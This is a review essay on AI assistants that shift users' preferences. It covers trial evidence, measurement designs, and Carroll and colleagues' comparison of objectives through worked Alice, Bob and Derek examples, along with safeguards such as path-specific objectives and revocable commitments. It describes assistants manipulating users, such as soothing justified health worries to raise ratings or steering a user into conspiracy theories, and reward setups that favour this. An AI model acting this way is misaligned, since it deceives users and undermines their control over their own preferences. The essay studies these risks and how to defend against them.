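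It's unclear how much of this reassurance applies to an assistant that drafts messages. Every draft has a length, so each one is a chance to influence how long the user wants messages to be. On the other hand, a long draft contains no argument for long drafts. The trial also didn't measure whether the small effect lasted. A side experiment paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

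### Weeks of ordinary use

The clearest shift in a stated preference comes from a 28-day trial with OpenAI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Random assignment decided whether they discussed personal topics, non-personal ones or whatever they liked. Before and after, they indicated whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues:

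| Assigned topic | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Everyone used the same product, so the difference comes from what people talked about, not from using AI as such. The trial began with 2,539 people, and those who dropped out or missed too many sessions may have reacted differently from the rest. It ended with the second survey, so nobody knows whether the preference lasted or whether people confided less in their friends.

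In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Judging by the group sizes, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had chosen AI before the conversation. The share therefore rose by only about 2 points among people who talked to an AI, and fell by about 17 among those who talked to a stranger. Without a group that had no conversation, the 25-point gap can't be attributed to the AI.

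People's beliefs also changed. Even those who had wanted a human rated the AI as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Some people may simply have learned what talking to an AI is like, which would make their new preference better informed.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that an assistant had more influence when it remembered its user. Over five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had their answers to a long survey. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but equally so in all three groups. With the first two versions, they also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Since no group went without a chatbot, these changes could partly reflect five days of thinking about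 difficult relationships.

How a chatbot treats users may matter more than what it remembers about them. After three weeks with sycophantic AI, participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a model's internal activity to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking. In trials with 3,534 people, users' desire to continue diverged from their enjoyment over four weeks, as can happen in dependence. Use over that period had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

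People who want to continue during a trial may not continue afterwards. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people reported having used the chatbot since, while 40 of 65 had kept playing the games. This is one of the few results on what people did after researchers stopped asking them to take part, and it gives no sign that the chatbot had formed a habit.

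### Records of real conversations

Large records of chatbot use cover more people than any trial, but nobody assigned those people to different conditions. Qiu and colleagues studied lock-in using WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They use "lock-in" to mean a whole population settling on the same beliefs, which is broader than holding one person to an earlier preference. As an early sign of lock-in, they measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages.

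If the double counting in the researchers' theoretical model also happens in practice, each new version trained on recent data might make ideas converge faster. On the main measure, variety turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a new version. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

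A new version may also attract different tasks, or the website's users may have changed for other reasons. The researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred. The topics people raise are also a poor measure of what they want, since someone who stops asking a chatbot about politics may hold the same views as before. In the researchers' simulations, 100 language-model agents that kept consulting a summary of their own opinions converged on extreme views, but their instructions specified how much to trust the summary.

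The same problem affects some findings from Shi and colleagues' trial. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI at the end, even after adjusting for their initial preference. But people who confided more in the chatbot gave it more feelings to validate, and they may have been warming to AI anyway.

### How the question changes the answer

An assistant can also change a person's answers without changing her preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, then showed them pairs of short routes and asked which was better. People can judge a route by the points collected along it or by how good the driver's decisions were. These standards conflict when a driver picks up a coin but ends up further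 from the goal.

The rules stayed the same, but the answers moved in three experiments:

- When the screen displayed each route's score by one standard, answers followed that standard more closely. This experiment had about 40 people per group.
- Training people to use one standard had the same effect, with 10 people per group. When they moved to a different game, only the training on points still worked.
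- Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers significantly towards points. Asking about "better decision-making" didn't shift them significantly towards decisions. There were nine people per group.

In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to promote a third standard significantly shifted answers towards decision quality instead. Designers therefore can't assume a new wording will have the effect they want.

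These changes can be useful. A learning algorithm has to assume that people judge by some standard, and it often learned the game's rules better from people who had been nudged towards the standard it assumed. But participants had learned the rules minutes earlier, so the study provides little evidence about how firmly people hold their own tastes. For a personal assistant, rewording a question or switching from pairs of drafts to star ratings could look like drift in the user's preferences.

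### How to measure induced drift

In a randomised trial with ratings from before and after, the average effect is the difference between two changes:

Induced drift = (after − before, with the assistant) − (after − before, without it)

If an assistant pushed half its users towards short drafts and half towards full ones, the two effects would cancel out in this average. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by counting each change as positive if it went in the direction the chatbot had argued for. A trial of drafts could likewise score each change by whether it went towards what the assistant had offered.

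Detecting small effects also requires large trials. Detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 120 people per group, while detecting one of 0.034 takes nearly 14,000. Collecting accurate ratings before the trial can cut these group sizes by half or more.

Researchers could randomly assign people to receive either short or full message drafts by default for three months. Everyone would then choose between the two side by side, and do so again a month later. If the groups differed at first but not a month later, the default would have created only a habit. If the difference remained, it would be good evidence of induced drift. Both groups should also rate the same drafts before and after the three months, using identically worded questions, and write some messages without help. These tests would show whether a change extends beyond what people accept from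 the assistant.

To study one person, researchers could withhold the assistant in randomly chosen weeks. But comparing her ratings with and without it would miss a lasting effect. Suppose each week of assistance permanently raises her preference by 0.1, and the weeks alternate, starting with assistance. At the end of each week her preference is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so it averages 0.2 both with and without the assistant. The researchers should instead compare how much her preference changes during each kind of week, which is 0.1 with the assistant and 0 without.

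Even then, weekly periods are too short. If her weekly ratings have a random error of 0.2, this comparison would need about five years to detect the effect reliably. With eight-week periods, the assistant moves her by 0.8 each time while the error stays the same, so four periods, or 32 weeks, would be about enough. But her ordinary drift also has longer to build up in each period, and if it is large, the trial would need more periods.

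## What an assistant should aim at when preferences change

Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's preferences an assistant should serve when those preferences conflict over time. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that request and order fast food. Learning her preferences better doesn't settle which one the assistant should follow, because it already knows both.

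In the second, harder version of the story, the assistant has learned during training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

### Eight objectives for the same ten weeks

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an assistant could have. Some invented numbers show how they differ. Suppose the story lasts ten weeks. Alice starts out careful about food, and without the assistant she would become relaxed about it after week 5. Careful Alice scores a week of healthy meals at 2 and a week of fast food at −4. Relaxed Alice scores them at −1 and 4. The assistant has four possible plans:

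- Hold: it orders only healthy meals and reminds her of her health so often that she stays careful throughout.
- Soothe: it orders fast food and plays down her worries, which makes her relaxed from week 2.
- Follow: it orders whatever she wants that week without trying to persuade her, so she becomes relaxed after week 5, as she would have anyway.
- Do nothing: this scores 0 whichever Alice judges it.

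| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Hold | Soothe | Follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total, with each week scored by her preference in that week | 20 | 32 | 30 |
| Final reward | The total, with every week scored by her preference at the end | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Initial reward | The total, with every week scored by her preference at the start | 20 | −40 | −10 |
| Natural-shift reward | The total, with each week scored by the preference she would have had then without the assistant | 5 | 0 | 30 |
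| Constrained real-time reward | The real-time total, using only plans that leave her preferences to develop as they would have without the assistant | Not allowed | Not allowed | 30 |
| Myopic reward | The current week's score alone, by her current preference | Ties with Follow | Rejected in week 1 | Ties with Hold |
| Privileged reward | The total, with every week scored by one preference that the developer considers correct (careful or relaxed) | 20 or −10 | −40 or 40 | −10 or 15 |
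| Unambiguous desirability | No single total: every preference she could come to have must score the plan at least as high as doing nothing | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Among plans that pass the last test, the assistant picks one that can't be improved for one preference without making it worse for another.

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through each week judges it. It works when the assistant can please her without changing her, but here it favours Soothe, because one bad week leads to nine good ones. It can even favour influence that every version of the person rejects. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the person would rather the assistant did nothing, both before and after being influenced. But they give higher scores overall once influenced, so real-time reward is highest if the assistant influences them at every step except the last.

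Final reward assumes that people judge best in hindsight. This helps with clickbait, since a reader who feels misled afterwards will score the headline badly. But the assistant only has to satisfy the person's final preferences, and it can influence what those are. With Bob, the user whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, real-time reward favours influence only from the third step. Under final reward, one step is enough, because Bob would score that step 100 after being influenced, whereas he would have scored inaction 10 if left alone. Carroll and colleagues consider standard reinforcement learning from human feedback similar to final reward, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

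Myopic reward removes the reason to soothe Alice, because the benefit comes only in later weeks. But it fails with clickbait, because it also ignores harm that comes later. Developers also can't always tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video site always recommends the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It chooses one video at a time, but the session includes everything the user watches afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that if the site keeps retraining on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the same policy as a system that plans ahead.

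### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Initial reward looks safe because the assistant can't change the preferences it is judged by. It works well for the original Bob, and the system never shows him conspiracy theories. In Alice's case it favours Hold, which locks her into her initial preferences. The assistant refuses her later requests, and its reminders prevent the change of mind that would have led to them.

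In a variant of the cooking game *Overcooked*, the human player at first cares only about the score and about delivering plates of soup, but doing a task makes her like it more. Each onion she puts in a pot moves her preference halfway towards onion work. A robot partner that maximises her initial reward would block her from putting an onion in a pot to keep her preference from changing, even when adding one would improve the score.

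Serving a person's initial preference can also cause them to lose it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he will dislike the life. An assistant that maximises his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him at it, even though he no longer has that ambition and now scores every step at −10.

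Natural-shift reward solves Alice's problem because it allows for the change she would have gone through anyway. It doesn't solve Derek's, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. The outcome is therefore still judged by his ambitious preferences, and the assistant still pushes him into poetry. Under final reward, the assistant follows a stranger plan. It keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he is ambitious when he looks back on the poetry and approves of it.

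Under the constrained version, the assistant leaves Derek alone, since making him a poet would change his preferences. But the constraint also rules out influence that people seek. A tutor who gets a student interested in mathematics has changed what the student wants, and so has a therapist who helps someone stop wanting to drink. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only plan the constraint allows is inaction.

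### Why the strictest rule often permits only inaction

Under unambiguous desirability, an assistant may influence a person's preferences as long as every possible version of that person prefers the plan to doing nothing. The example that best supports this rule is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career.

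Bob's case has no such agreement. Each conspiracy theory scores 110 below inaction by the original Bob's standard, so any plan that includes one fails. Relaxed Alice rejects Hold, and careful Alice rejects both Soothe and Follow. But a mixture of seven weeks of healthy meals and three of fast food would pass, scoring 2 by careful Alice's standard and 5 by relaxed Alice's.

This compromise depends on how strongly the two Alices disagree. If careful Alice scored fast food at −10, she would need at least five healthy weeks to make up for each week of it. Relaxed Alice would accept at most four, so inaction would be the only option left. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend inaction in many real situations, and argue that it needs a further standard for evaluating preference change.

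Oddly, the rule also leaves an assistant with fewer ways to help Alice as it gains ways to change her preferences, because it counts every preference the assistant could produce, including those that only manipulation could produce. An assistant able to make Alice hate vegetables could order a salad only if an Alice who hates vegetables would approve.

### Whose preference counts

The scores alone can't determine which objective is right. The examples of Bob and the digital personal trainer have the same scores, so any formula that uses only the scores must give the same answer for both, even if only one of the changes seems welcome. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which preference should take priority, mostly for people making decisions about their own lives.

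An assistant could aim to satisfy the person's present preferences. In Parfit's present-aim theory, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, a person's current aims should guide what they do, and their future aims get no special weight. Judged by Alice's aims in week 1, her assistant should refuse to order fast food in week 6, but judged by her aims in week 6, it should order it. An assistant that asks again each week will always follow her latest wish, which respects her authority over her own life. But once soothing has changed what she wants, the assistant no longer protects her from it.

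Parfit (1973) suggests in *Later selves and moral principles* that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. If the Alice of week 6 is simply the same person who made the earlier request, she can withdraw it, but if being the same person is a matter of degree, the request starts to look like someone else's, and that person might have a claim of her own.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group and argues for using a weighted average of what they value. A past self can earn weight by making a sacrifice that benefits the present one. If careful Alice gave up food she loved and relaxed Alice is healthier for it, the earlier request should perhaps still have some weight.

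Giving weight to both of Alice's selves doesn't necessarily lead to a mix of healthy meals and fast food. If careful Alice has weight w and relaxed Alice has weight 1 − w, a healthy week is worth 3w − 1 and a fast-food week is worth 4 − 8w. Healthy meals are better every week if w is above about 0.45, and fast food is better every week if w is below that. A tiny change in w near that threshold can switch all ten weeks.

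The average also requires both Alices to use the same scale. With equal weights, the assistant orders healthy meals. If all of relaxed Alice's scores doubled merely because she expressed herself more strongly, the assistant would order fast food. Carroll and colleagues raise two further problems. Reassessing the weights at each decision could lead to inconsistent plans, and someone's current preferences may already include how much they care about their future selves.

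A third approach is to aim for what Alice would want if she were better informed and thought more clearly. This separates accurate reassurance about exaggerated worries, which helps her, from playing down justified ones, which deceives her, even though the two look the same in the scores. But better information may not settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health. Nobody can observe the ideal Alice either, so the assistant would have to guess what she thinks.

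Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, examines a test from the literature on nudging, which considers a nudge legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. Soothe passes because relaxed Alice is content. Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew proposes a stronger condition, which Soothe fails because careful Alice objects: people must agree both before and after the nudge that it is beneficial. Unambiguous desirability extends this idea to longer plans, and it tends towards inaction because it also requires agreement.

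Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how an assistant may change someone, two of which resemble these tests. The first limits conflict between layers of preference, such as Alice's craving and her commitment to her health. The second limits how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back on the whole history from its end. Soothe could satisfy both, because relaxed Alice no longer feels torn and has no regrets. Their other requirements, that beliefs stay well grounded and that influence stays within bounds, would have to exclude it. They present the framework as a starting point and don't yet specify those bounds.

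Tan and colleagues argue that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, rather than aim at preferences at all. They say the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. Under one plausible standard, the assistant would remind Alice once of what she had asked, then order the food if she insisted. It would never play down her worries to get a better rating. This seems close to how a considerate human assistant would behave. But Alice has asked her assistant to be both a health coach and someone who takes her food orders, and a coach might reasonably push harder.

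### Legitimate and illegitimate change

We can also judge Soothe by how Alice's preference changed, regardless of what it changed to. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In Nora Ammann's account, the legitimacy of a change depends mainly on how far the person determines the process herself, including whether she can slow, stop or redirect it.

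Suppose Alice tries the diet for five weeks, finds it miserable and decides that she prefers a shorter, happier life. On this account the change is legitimate, and an assistant would wrong her by holding her to her old request. If she instead relaxes about the diet because the assistant quietly selects reassuring messages that raise its ratings, the change is much harder to defend, since she can't redirect a process she doesn't know about. Neither judgment depends on whether fast food is good for her.

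Many real cases would fall between legitimate and illegitimate change. The assistant might list burgers first because most users order them, and Alice might gradually get used to them. She could have scrolled down at any time but had no reason to. It is also unclear what the assistant should do after an illegitimate change. If Alice is now relaxed because the assistant soothed her, restoring her old worries would require influencing her again, this time against her current wishes.

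### Penalties for departing from the baseline

Some safeguards don't require a complete answer to these questions. One is to subtract a penalty for each week a person's preference differs from the inaction baseline. Soothe makes Alice relaxed in weeks 2 to 5, when she would otherwise have been careful. Soothe's real-time reward is only 2 points higher than Follow's, so over those four weeks any penalty above 0.5 per week makes Follow the better plan.

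The developer has to estimate the baseline, choose a measure of distance from it and set the size of the penalty. A wrong baseline can reverse the penalty's effect. If the assistant wrongly predicts that Alice would have relaxed after week 1 anyway, Soothe incurs no penalty and Follow incurs one for four weeks.

Even a good forecast leaves out surprises. Suppose a doctor tells Alice in week 3 that her diet is too strict, and she relaxes it. If the baseline doesn't account for this, the assistant can lower its penalty by persuading her to be careful again, so a penalty meant to prevent influence rewards it.

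### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove a system's incentive to influence a person's preferences without giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They call part of a system's environment delicate if it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what it should be. A person's preferences are a typical example. Training then has three steps.

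1. Forecast how the delicate part would develop under some default behaviour.
2. Score each possible action as if the delicate part followed that forecast, whatever the action would really do to it.
3. Train the system to maximise this score.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its options as if the person stayed put, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

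For Alice, the method gives the same scores as natural-shift reward, 0 for Soothe and 30 for Follow. The assistant gains nothing by making her relaxed early, because it scores weeks 2 to 5 as if she were still careful. The assistant can also start a new forecast from her current preference at each decision, so it accepts a change that a doctor brought about, but also any change that it has caused by accident. The method has the same problem as natural-shift reward with Derek, because the assistant would still turn him into a poet.

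The forecast is the difficult part. Developers can simulate the person under a default policy they trust, use a rule for how such preferences usually develop, or assume the preference stays as it is now. The last option is the easiest, but over a long horizon it comes close to initial reward. Experiments alone can't identify the quantities the method needs for effects more than one step ahead, so developers also have to make causal assumptions.

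Farquhar and colleagues tested all three options in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Each option slowed the drift in readers' interests compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Rotating learners between groups of readers, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommendations more accurate.

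Interests still drifted under every method, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A recommender that predicts well keeps showing people the same topics, which strengthens those interests whether or not it is rewarded for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not meant to change it are unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove this. Stability would be a risky assumption for message drafts or meals, where every choice could create a habit.

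### Commitments that the user can revoke

Alice's first request was a safeguard, because she asked the assistant to resist her later self. Kanwal and Tran suggest that commitment mechanisms could help people keep their everyday choices in line with their longer-term goals. It is hard to decide how she can take such a commitment back, because the assistant has to protect her from a craving without binding her permanently.

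A delay is one compromise between the two. Alice could agree in advance that she can cancel the rule at any time, but that the cancellation takes effect only if she still wants it a day later. Suppose she has a 10% chance each week of cancelling on impulse. Without a delay, the rule has a 35% chance of surviving ten weeks. With the delay, that chance rises to 82% if only one impulse in five lasts a day.

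The length of the delay depends on an estimate of how long Alice's impulses last compared with her real changes of mind. The delay fails if her mood lasts for weeks, or if she has an urgent reason to cancel, such as new medical advice. It also fails if the assistant spends the day persuading her. An assistant that gets better ratings when she cancels has an incentive to persuade her, so its training shouldn't reward it for either outcome. Giving the rule an expiry date would also help, since it would lapse unless she renewed it.

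### Confirmation and editable memory

When the assistant infers a lasting change, it can ask the user before acting on it. After three orders of fast food, it might ask Alice whether she has given up her goal or is making exceptions. To decide whether to ask, the assistant has to estimate how likely a real change is and whether a mistake would be worse for her than the interruption. Dey and colleagues found that current models often misjudge when to ask.

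Asking Alice to confirm what the assistant has inferred protects her if it has misread her, but not if it has changed what she wants. After the assistant has soothed her for weeks, she would sincerely confirm that she no longer worries about her health. The wording of the question could also steer her answer, and if the assistant asks too often, she may agree without reading. The assistant would learn more by showing her the original request and what it has done since, then asking whether she wants to keep, change or drop the request.

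This requires a memory that she can read and edit. Each entry could give the preference, its date, whether she stated it or the assistant inferred it, and what the assistant was recommending at the time. The assistant would have to estimate which past behaviour led to each inference. This is difficult if it stores her preferences as a list of numbers.

A correct entry also doesn't guarantee correct behaviour, since models in *HorizonBench* often chose the wrong reply even after the user stated her new preference. Many people may never open the list. If Alice does, she edits it according to her current preferences, including any the assistant gave her.

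For that reason, when Alice changes an entry, the memory should keep her earlier statements as a dated history unless she asks to delete them. Pettigrew's stronger test requires her view from both before and after a change. By the time anyone asks for her earlier view, Alice may no longer be as careful as she was, and her own words from week 1 would be the best evidence of what she thought then.
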